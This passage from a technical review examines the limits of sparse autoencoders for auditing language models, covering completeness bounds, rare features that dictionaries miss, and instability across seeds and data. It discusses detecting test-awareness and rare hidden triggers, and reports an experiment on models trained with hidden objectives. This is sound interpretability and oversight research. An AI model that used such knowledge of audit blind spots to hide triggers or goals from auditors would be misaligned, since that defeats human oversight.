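Defenders of SAEs can accept nearly all of these results and reply that they test SAEs on the wrong task. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. A comment in the LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that the probing results are not very important to someone who only ever wanted SAEs for discovering features without labels. It calls them a negative update for anyone who had hoped for more, because a method that captures the model's concepts but not the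 ones people need is much less useful in practice. Lamsiyah and colleagues also separate the two uses, and treat a reusable vocabulary of features as potentially valuable for exploration even where probes predict better.

The reply is sound for the early stages of an investigation, when false alarms and misses do little harm. In one small example, the question-mark feature exposed a difference in punctuation that nobody had been looking for, and it didn't have to detect questions perfectly to do so.

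The argument is weaker when a developer uses a discovered feature as evidence. The developer needs to know the feature's precision and recall on realistic prompts before treating its firing as evidence that the model recognised a test, or its failure to fire as evidence that the model did not. Measuring precision and recall requires labelled examples that include near misses and many kinds of test. The developer could also use those examples to train a linear probe, which has usually been the better detector in comparisons so far.

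## Whether the dictionary contains everything that drives the behaviour

Tests of precision and recall apply only to features in the dictionary. If a model's behaviour depends on something that no feature represents, an auditor can check every label and still miss it. This problem was obvious in the older methods, because a person drew up the list of concepts and could leave one out. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that a TCAV score shows only whether a concept is related to a prediction. A user might find several concepts with mild effects and never find the one that matters most.

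### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how much a list of concepts leaves out. They record the dot products between an activation and each concept's direction, and set the low ones to zero. A small network then learns to turn these concept scores back into an activation, and the model's own later layers use that activation to make a prediction. The completeness score is

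η = (A_concepts − A_guess) ÷ (A_model − A_guess)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy that anyone can reach from the concept scores, A_model is the accuracy of the original model, and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. If these are 80%, 90% and 50%, the score is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

The effect of a missing concept on this score depends on how often the concept matters. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others, and the model's output is 1 if an odd number of concepts are present. Predicting the output without one of the concepts is no better than guessing, so leaving out any one of them lowers the score from 1 to 0. But if a hidden trigger changes a model's answer on one input in 10,000, leaving it out can change the accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and the score would hardly move.

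To check their method against a known answer, Yeh and colleagues generated images containing up to 15 shapes in random colours. The network had to predict 15 labels that depended only on the first five shapes. They then extracted five concepts using several methods. Theirs chose directions that made the concepts as complete as possible, while keeping each direction close to a consistent set of image patches. People looked at the ten patches nearest to each concept and picked the shape that the patches had in common. Every participant identified all five relevant shapes with this method, compared with an average of between 2.75 and 3.88 for the four alternatives, which mostly grouped similar patches without regard to the network's predictions.

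The researchers built these images from recognisable shapes, so a complete set of nameable concepts was certain to exist. Their experiment on film reviews had no such guarantee. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. One concept clearly responded to harsh criticism and another to strong praise. The most frequent words for a third were "movies", "like" and "see", and the researchers could only suggest that it seemed to concern the plot. Yet its importance score was 0.174, higher than the 0.141 for strong praise. Yeh and colleagues warn that if completeness is very high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be basing its decisions on something hard to explain.

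Leakage makes high scores even less informative. With a baseline of about 25% for guessing among the four digits, the formula above would give the 100 random concepts in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment a completeness of about 0.91.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the completeness score measures whether concepts are sufficient for a prediction, while TCAV measures whether a concept is necessary for it. Being a cat is necessary for being a Persian cat but isn't sufficient. An auditor who wants to know whether a dictionary contains everything that drives a behaviour needs evidence that its features are sufficient for that behaviour, and strong links between single features and the behaviour don't provide it, even if there are many of them.

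### From reconstruction error to completeness

One result in the unifying framework of Kůr and colleagues favours sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It applies to any method that encodes a model's activations as concepts and decodes them again, and it relates the reconstruction error to two errors in the model's output. All three are root-mean-square errors over the inputs.

- **Fidelity error** is the difference between the model's output and the output that its later layers produce from the rebuilt activation.
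- **Completeness error** is the difference between the model's output and the best prediction of it that any function could make from the feature strengths.

The result is

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the later layers, an upper limit on how much they can magnify a difference between two activations. If L is 0.2, moving an activation by 10 changes the output by at most 2.

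On any input, the original and rebuilt activations differ by the reconstruction error, so the two outputs differ by at most L times that error. This bound still holds after squaring, averaging and taking the root, which gives the right-hand inequality. The left-hand inequality holds because completeness is measured using the best function of the feature strengths, which must do at least as well as rebuilding the activation and running the later layers on it.

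This version compares predictions with the model's own outputs, whereas the older completeness score compares them with the correct answers. This suits an audit because the set of features must also account for the model's mistakes.

A concept activation vector has no decoder, so it has no reconstruction error and the inequality does not apply to it. A concept bottleneck model passes trivially because it computes its answer from its concept scores. If its list lacks a concept that matters, the problem shows up as leakage instead. With an SAE, developers already measure reconstruction error during training. If L is known, the inequality turns this error into an upper limit on how much of the output the features fail to account for, without anyone having to guess which concept might be missing. This is the strongest formal argument that SAEs avoid the old problem of incomplete lists.

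Kůr and colleagues compared the bound with actual errors on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five methods, including an SAE with 5, 25 or 50 features. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound, and one stage earlier it was about a tenth. Much of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the output. The researchers also trained replacements for the decoder and later layers to see whether the concepts contained useful information that the original decoder and layers had missed. The replacements reduced the error by at most about 9%.

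The bound was easier to use in this experiment than it would be in a language model, because the dictionaries were tiny and the later part of the network amounted to one linear layer, which let the researchers calculate L exactly. When many layers follow, a developer can multiply the limits for each layer, but Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that the product may be far too pessimistic. If each of 20 layers could at most double a difference, the product would be about a million.

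### What an average error can hide

Even when the constant L is known, the limit it gives may be too loose to use. Suppose the reconstruction error is 30 and L is 0.2, so the output error is at most 6. If the output is a model's score for refusing a request minus its score for complying, and this margin is typically 2, an error of 6 could turn nearly every refusal into compliance. The real error may be smaller, and with the same slack as in the image classifier it would be between 0.6 and 1.5. But the inequality doesn't guarantee this, so the developer would have to run the model on rebuilt activations and measure the fidelity error directly.

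Averages also conceal rare failures. Suppose that an SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly except on one input in 10,000, where the error is 50. The root-mean-square error is

√(50² ÷ 10,000) = 0.5

With L at 0.2, the average output error is at most 0.1, but the output on the exceptional input could change by 10. If the error on all other inputs is 30 instead of zero, the exceptional input raises the overall error only from 30 to 30.003. A developer watching the overall error would not notice that the features omit the cause of a rare behaviour.

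The average error would have to be very small to exclude such cases. To guarantee that the output error exceeds 2 on no more than one input in 10,000, a developer needs a fidelity error of at most 2 ÷ √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the margin. It is more practical to use the first step of the proof, which holds for each input separately. The developer can calculate the error on every audit prompt and report the largest errors. This covers the audit prompts but gives no assurance about a trigger that nobody tried.

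### The unexplained remainder

The size of the reconstruction error does not show what the dictionary misses. An auditor could largely ignore the missing part if it were random noise, but Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found early evidence that it has structure. Across published SAEs for three open language models, linear predictions from the original activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error itself, including its direction.

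Larger dictionaries reduced the part of the error that the formula could predict. But in the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, the rest of the error stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active features stayed fixed. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

If the unpredictable part consisted of features that the SAE had not yet learned, it should have shrunk as the dictionary grew. When an error is the sum of missing features whose directions hardly overlap, a linear formula should predict its squared length, but Engels and colleagues found that the formula worked noticeably less well for the unpredictable part. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its labels were about five percentage points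 less accurate. These differences are modest, but they also suggest that the unpredictable part is not simply a sum of missing features. Restoring either part to the rebuilt activation improved the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model used both.

It is risky to assume that a larger dictionary of the same kind will eventually capture everything. Because a dictionary's errors are predictable, an auditor can identify in advance the passages it is likely to describe poorly. On those passages, an inactive feature is weaker evidence that the concept is absent.

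### Why rare concepts go missing

Some of the remainder consists of concepts the dictionary has no room for. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat SAE training as distributing a limited number of features among concepts. In the simplest version, each concept has its own single direction. Adding a feature for a concept lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the concept occurs, so the best dictionary of N features has one for each of the N most common concepts. They note that this agrees with Anthropic's observation that SAEs learn features roughly in order of how often the concepts occur in the data.

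The outlook is worse if some common concepts, such as colour or time of day, vary continuously. A model may represent the values of such a concept as points along a curve, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss on the concept by giving each small stretch of the curve its own feature.

Suppose a common concept, present in 10% of inputs, already has features in the dictionary, and one more would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.001. The average gain over all inputs is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. Suppose also that a rare concept, present in one of every 100,000 inputs, has no feature yet, and adding one would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.9. The average gain is 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009. Training would therefore favour another feature for the common concept over the first feature for the rare one, because the average gain is about 11 times larger.

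In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, concepts competed for features, and a dictionary of 100 million features ended up representing only 3 million different concepts. Most of the features went to the most common concept, which was the only one that varied along a curve. The result depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra feature declines. When the researchers trained SAEs on artificial curved concepts that also varied in strength, the benefit ran out early and the problem did not arise. They leave open which case describes real models.

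In a small example from real images, an SAE missed a rare concept that an annotator's list included. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for SAE features that match the attributes in the bird photographs. For "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved with the best-matching feature showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the attribute's rarity. Very few photographs contain it, so training put too little pressure on the SAE to learn a feature for it.

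Lamsiyah and colleagues report that developers can improve their chances of finding rare concepts by training the dictionary on specialised text, or by using a training objective that puts more weight on badly reconstructed examples. Choosing the text still requires some idea of where the missing concept is likely to occur.

### Tests with known features

No one has a full list of the features in a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions and check whether the SAEs find those directions.

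Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random dictionaries scored nearly as well as trained ones on common measures, ran such a test with 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, and one found only 3.

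In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three each recovered between 7% and 9%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common.

This test may be harsher than real conditions. Its random directions overlap heavily because there are so many of them in only 100 dimensions. By a rough calculation, the typical cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) designed to resemble language models more closely. That benchmark has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Some of its concepts tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader concept is present.

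The best SAE there matched known features with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the correct answers. The type of SAE that reconstructed activations best was poor at recovering features. Increasing the overlap between directions improved its reconstruction but worsened its recovery, apparently because it used the overlaps to fit the activations more closely.

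The score of 0.88 also does not reflect missing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used dictionaries with 4,096 entries because they assume that an SAE for a language model always has fewer entries than the model has features. At least 12,288 of the known features, or three quarters, therefore had no entry of their own. These features could not lower the F1 score, because the researchers averaged it over the dictionary's entries. A developer who reports only how well the features in a dictionary work would also leave out how many are missing.

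*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its training method, which comes with a mathematical guarantee of recovery, reportedly found nearly all of 4,096 artificial features in 128 dimensions. Only three were active at a time, which makes the task easier. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that ordinary SAEs generally fail to recover every feature unless very few are active at once.

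Recovery also depends on assumptions that nobody can check in a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an artificial test in which the method with the guarantee recovered 100% of the features when its settings covered the true range of feature frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. In the same test, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the researchers allowed 50 active features instead of 20.

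The tests behind these percentages use different artificial data and different rules for deciding what counts as a match, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out in a review of such tests, so combining the percentages would not give a valid estimate of how much a real dictionary lacks. The tests do show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that every concept in their benchmark has its own direction, as SAEs assume, so the failures there cannot come from a wrong assumption about how models represent concepts.

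### Concepts spread over several features

That assumption may also be wrong in a real model. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B represents days, ages, temperatures and colours along curved shapes. When they moved an activation smoothly from the position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly too, so the model appears to use the shape.

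A dictionary can rebuild a model's activations exactly and still lack a feature for a concept. Suppose that a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday in the east and the others following anticlockwise. A dictionary with four features, pointing east, north, west and south, can rebuild every day exactly. Wednesday has no feature of its own and is rebuilt as 0.97 × north plus 0.22 × west.

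| Day | Strength of "north" |
|---|---|
| Monday | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 0.43 |
| Friday to Sunday | 0 |

A language model given these strengths might label the feature "midweek". The reconstruction error is zero, but someone who searched the labels for "Wednesday" would find nothing. A dictionary with seven features, one for each day, would also have zero error, and the search would succeed. The sparsity penalty favours this dictionary because Wednesday then needs a total strength of 1 instead of about 1.2. A tight limit on dictionary size, however, favours the version with four features.

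Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs tend to fall between these two arrangements. Several redundant features each cover part of a curve, they divide some parts much more finely than others, and no small group describes the whole. The researchers call this dilution, and warn that anyone who examines these features one at a time may find no meaning in them or see a false one. They had some success regrouping the features by analysing which tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other, but they consider this unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things.

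Concepts that people treat as present or absent can have the same problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that groups of features matched the annotated attributes in the bird photographs better than single features did. If a model represents "this is a test" as a matter of degree, or represents several kinds of test in related positions, an auditor may find many partial features but no single feature that fits the label.

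### Complete reconstructions and complete labels

A dictionary can even be complete without explaining anything. A dictionary with two features for each neuron, one pointing in the neuron's positive direction and one in its negative direction, can rebuild every activation exactly, so by the inequality its completeness error is zero. But these features are just the neurons, with all the jumbled meanings that led researchers to train SAEs. Kůr and colleagues therefore guarantee only that outputs can be recovered, and leave the meaning of the concepts to separate tests.

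An audit needs a complete set of features that have reliable labels. The inequality can also help measure how complete that set is, because it holds for any encoder and decoder, including a dictionary from which the developer has removed every feature whose label failed testing. In the earlier example with three neurons, reconstructing the activation from "exam instructions" and "direct address" lost a tenth of its squared length. If "direct address" fails its tests and the developer removes it, the loss rises to a fifth.

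The developer can then rebuild the activations from only the reliably labelled features and run the model on them. If the behaviour under investigation disappears but the full dictionary preserves it, the explanation depends on features without reliable labels. If the behaviour disappears even with the full dictionary, the reconstruction error may contain something the behaviour depends on.

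## Whether the explanation changes with the data and the training run

The checks described so far use one dictionary and one set of labels. Another auditor might have labelled the same features using different examples, or retrained the dictionary and got different features. If the explanation changes while the model stays the same, some of what the explanation says comes from the auditor's data or from chance.

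### One classifier, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation changes with the data used to produce it. They explained an image network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 labelled images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection. The network and the methods stayed the same, so any difference between the explanations had to come from the images and their labels.

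The simplest of their three methods predicts the network's answer from the concepts that annotators marked in each image. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with the Pascal dataset.

Network Dissection was used to name 123 neurons twice, once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal. The paper's main text counts 60 neurons with very different names, while its appendix, which lists all 123, counts 69. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Both names could be right for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, but only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's threshold for both concepts. The remaining neurons had the same name with both datasets or similar names, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

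The third method was TCAV, with vectors for 32 fairly common concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly unrelated. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average between the paired vectors was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table, and either figure corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees.

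This last result is slightly less damaging than it looks, because vectors that point in different directions can give the same scores. Suppose two neurons always have equal values. A vector that reads only the first neuron and a vector that reads only the second are at right angles, but they give identical scores on every image. Their scores would differ only if something, such as an intervention, changed one neuron without the other. To find out whether the ADE20k and Pascal vectors detect the same thing, a researcher would have to test each one on the other dataset's images.

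The images in Pascal and ADE20k differ a great deal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how well each dataset suits the network, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's final layer to reproduce its original predictions on that dataset's images. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, even though it could use all the information in the activations, not just the labelled concepts.

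The study recommends choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. An auditor of a language model can only partly follow this advice, because the prompts of most interest, such as disguised tests, may be unlike most of the training text. The evidence is also limited because the study tried each method on only one network.

### Concepts that are hard to learn or to use

A concept can explain a prediction only if the network can recognise the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well classifiers detect concepts and scenes, using average precision adjusted for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom, so it is doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by first recognising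 these objects.

The scenes had an advantage in the comparison because a whole network had been trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on another network's activations. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features avoid this problem because the SAE computes them directly from the activations. The problem still applies to their labels, since the concept a label names may be hard to detect from the same activations even when the feature is easy to compute.

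The researchers also asked 125 people to use concept-based explanations. Participants marked which of the listed concepts they saw in an image, then guessed which of four scenes the network had chosen. A comparison group saw example images instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
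| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and led to more missed concepts, and no list helped participants much more than the example images did. When participants chose their preferred length, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% picked 64. The recommended limit of 32 is based on these preferences, because nobody had to work with a longer list.

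A dictionary exceeds this limit. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), one common type of SAE keeps an average of 80 or 160 features active per token. No auditor can read all of these for a long transcript, so someone has to choose which features to look at, and that choice usually depends on another set of examples.

### Labels that change with the text

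Explanations of language models had a similar problem before SAEs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave a large set of sentences to BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ones that most activated a neuron. These sentences seemed to share a pattern, but a different dataset produced a different pattern for the same neuron. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

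Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations and the narrow range of sentences in any ordinary collection of text. According to the survey, the activations for sentences from the same dataset cluster together, distinctly enough that a simple classifier can identify the dataset from them. The sentences that activate a neuron most may therefore share something peculiar to their cluster. The survey adds that some directions in BERT remained meaningful across datasets.

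The illusion also occurred for linear combinations of neurons, so moving from neurons to other directions does not remove it. Suppose an SAE feature fires on any text that sets out requirements for an answer. An auditor who labels it from exam papers might call it "this is a test", and one who uses business emails might call it "instructions to a supplier". Each label would fit the examples its auditor saw, but only the first would support a claim that the model recognised a test.

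SAE features are somewhat protected from misleading labels because they are zero on most inputs. In any dataset, some sentences will activate a given neuron more than the rest, whether or not they contain anything the neuron specifically detects. But if an SAE feature never fires on a dataset, there are no examples from which to give it a misleading label.

### Where data enters a dictionary audit

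An audit with a dictionary depends on at least four sets of data.

| Data | What it determines | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| SAE training text | Which features exist | Direct tests of the amount and selection of text |
| Labelling examples | What the features are called | The BERT experiments, and isolated cases of misleading SAE labels |
| Contrasting prompts, with and without a concept | Which features the auditor examines | Tests of whether the chosen features respond to superficial cues, but little on whether other prompts would lead to other features |
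| Calibration set | How strongly a feature must fire to count | Little direct evidence |

The clearest gap in the literature on SAEs is that no study appears to have labeled one dictionary from two collections of text and counted the labels that change. This would be a direct counterpart to the experiment with ADE20k and Pascal, and it would require far fewer resources than training a dictionary.

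An audit can depend on calibration data even when the auditor sets no threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of SAE that keeps the strongest activations in each batch during training, then uses a fixed cut-off estimated from the training data. A feature whose activation falls just below that cut-off is recorded as inactive, but a cut-off estimated from different data could have counted it as active. Any further threshold that a developer sets for an audit also depends on the data used to set it. If 1% of ordinary web pages exceed the threshold, a much larger share of programming exercises might.

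### Training the dictionary again

Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, so two runs on the same data can start differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary to a unique partner in the other, choosing the matches that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the directions that detect features and once for those that rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

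By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Among nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

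Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. A good label therefore does not show that another run would have produced the feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, again changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training text reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off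 at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

The researchers then tested the effect of removing features from the reconstruction. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This result is more reassuring for a general description of the model than for an audit, because averages over ordinary text hide rare failures, and the unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones.

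Training a few more dictionaries would not help much with the unstable group. If a feature appears in 5% of runs, the chance that ten new runs all lack it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Features that recur across seeds in a trained model are unlikely to be mere products of the SAE method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, very few features reappeared across seeds, although automatic labels could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had also found. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone doesn't validate a feature's meaning. Absorption, for example, results from the training objective, so a "starts with S" feature could recur in every run and miss the same S-words each time.

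Changing the size of a dictionary also changes which features it contains. Of the 1,536 features in one of Leask and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction of the model's activations, so they supplied information it had lacked.

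Larger dictionaries also contained combinations of features from smaller ones. To study these, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the split was incomplete. An auditor with a small dictionary might find "scientists" active where an auditor with a large one finds "Albert Einstein". The researchers conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes.

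Ghosh and colleagues changed the amount of training text. They compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, using the same kind of matching as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for dictionaries with 16,384 features:

| Training tokens | Both comparisons give the same partner | Partner is also a close match (above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
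| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

After training on 25 million tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference dictionary's, but only about one feature in six was a close match. In one pair of features from another type of dictionary, the one trained on less text responded to medical topics, while the other responded to mathematical expressions and code. An auditor could therefore cite different features depending on which dictionary they used, even if both reconstruct about equally well.

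The comparison may understate the problem. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random values. The overlap would probably be lower if the starting values were different.

The choice of text mattered as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that picks activations as far as possible from those already chosen. The second method gave features with better label scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstructions, because it favoured unusually large activations. A developer who chose training data by label score alone could get a dictionary that is easier to describe but less faithful to the model's typical activity.

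### Why many dictionaries fit equally well

The training objective can have several equally good solutions. Suppose that a model's activations lie in a plane, all have length 1 and point in every direction equally often. Three features at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild any of these activations with at most two features active. Three features at 60°, 180° and 300° can do the same. The total strengths they need depend on where the activation points:

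| Direction of the activation | Total strength with features at 0°, 120°, 240° | Total strength with features at 60°, 180°, 300° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 60° | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly and have the same sparsity penalty when averaged over all directions. The objective therefore favors neither, and the random starting values determine which one training produces. No feature in one dictionary has a similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so comparing them would show no features in common.

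If the training text produced more activations near 60°, 180° and 300°, the second dictionary would have the lower penalty. The same model would then yield different features because the text was different.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in real dictionaries. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the directions that best summarised one run's unstable features did almost as well for another's. The runs seemed to divide the same region of the activations differently. An artificial test produced the same pattern. It used 100 known directions, with 80 spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

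Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, although better ones may exist elsewhere. Training from different starting values can end at different local optima.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed random share of it will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it, if four conditions hold. The two runs must have the same objective, their average losses must settle to the same values, training must find the best dictionary, and only one set of features can be best. Local optima violate the third condition and the plane violates the fourth, so more data alone cannot guarantee agreement.

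### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

A developer can choose a more stable type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, with similar numbers of active features:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, which learns several sparsity levels at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
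| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more stable dictionary types reconstruct activations less accurately in this comparison. To avoid that trade-off, the researchers pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK dictionary. But this method tends to leave out unstable features, which tend to be rare, and an auditor may be looking for something rare.

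Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where features can point. An ordinary SAE can place a feature anywhere in the space of activations. In their version, the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ

where each row of C is a typical activation, found by grouping the data into 32,000 clusters. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every row of WC is an average of typical activations. Λ allows each feature a small deviation from that average. Without Λ, no feature can point to a place far from any real data.

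On DINOv2, an image network, this raised the average similarity between matched features from different runs to 0.927, from 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The variance explained was almost the same, at 89.3% compared with 89.5%. In artificial collages of known objects, the best single feature for each object was also more accurate, at about 94% compared with 81%.

Part of the gain in stability may come from the set-up. In the published code outline, each feature starts as one of the cluster centres, so runs that share centres start with the same dictionary. Another concern is that the method ties features to whichever data the developer collected. Fel and colleagues report that changing only 5% or 10% of the images also made ordinary SAEs unstable. Their experiments cover only image networks. Similarly, Rocchi and colleagues' proposal to use human-labelled concepts as partial anchors makes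 the result depend on the labels.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) keep the dictionary fixed instead of training a new one for every audit. They train a shared dictionary, the atlas, on the activations of four language models and label its features once. To audit a fifth model, they run the same text through all five models and fit only a linear map from the atlas's feature strengths to the new model's activations. A small SAE then learns features from whatever the map does not reconstruct. In principle, this second dictionary isolates what is unusual about the audited model.

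The method was tested on two models, Mistral and Qwen, that had been trained to have hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The second dictionary's features were ranked by how much more active they were on transcripts showing the objective than on control transcripts. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three seeds for each model). On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained jointly on two models.

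For an audit, a conclusion that holds across three seeds is more useful than a high average similarity between features. But the researchers already had prompts that brought out each objective, and they trained the second dictionary on the resulting transcripts. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would lack those prompts. The comparison with other methods also covers only Mistral.

The atlas also replaces the choice of a probe dataset with a choice of reference models. It left 53% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained when Qwen was one of the four models, and 73% when Qwen was the audited model. Wu and Che found a group of features for law-and-order political framing in the part of Qwen that the atlas missed, but they note that more closely related reference models might have accounted for it. Conversely, if all the reference models had learned to recognise tests, the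 atlas could account for that ability, and nothing in the second dictionary would draw an auditor's attention to it.

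## Whether changing a feature changes behaviour as its label predicts

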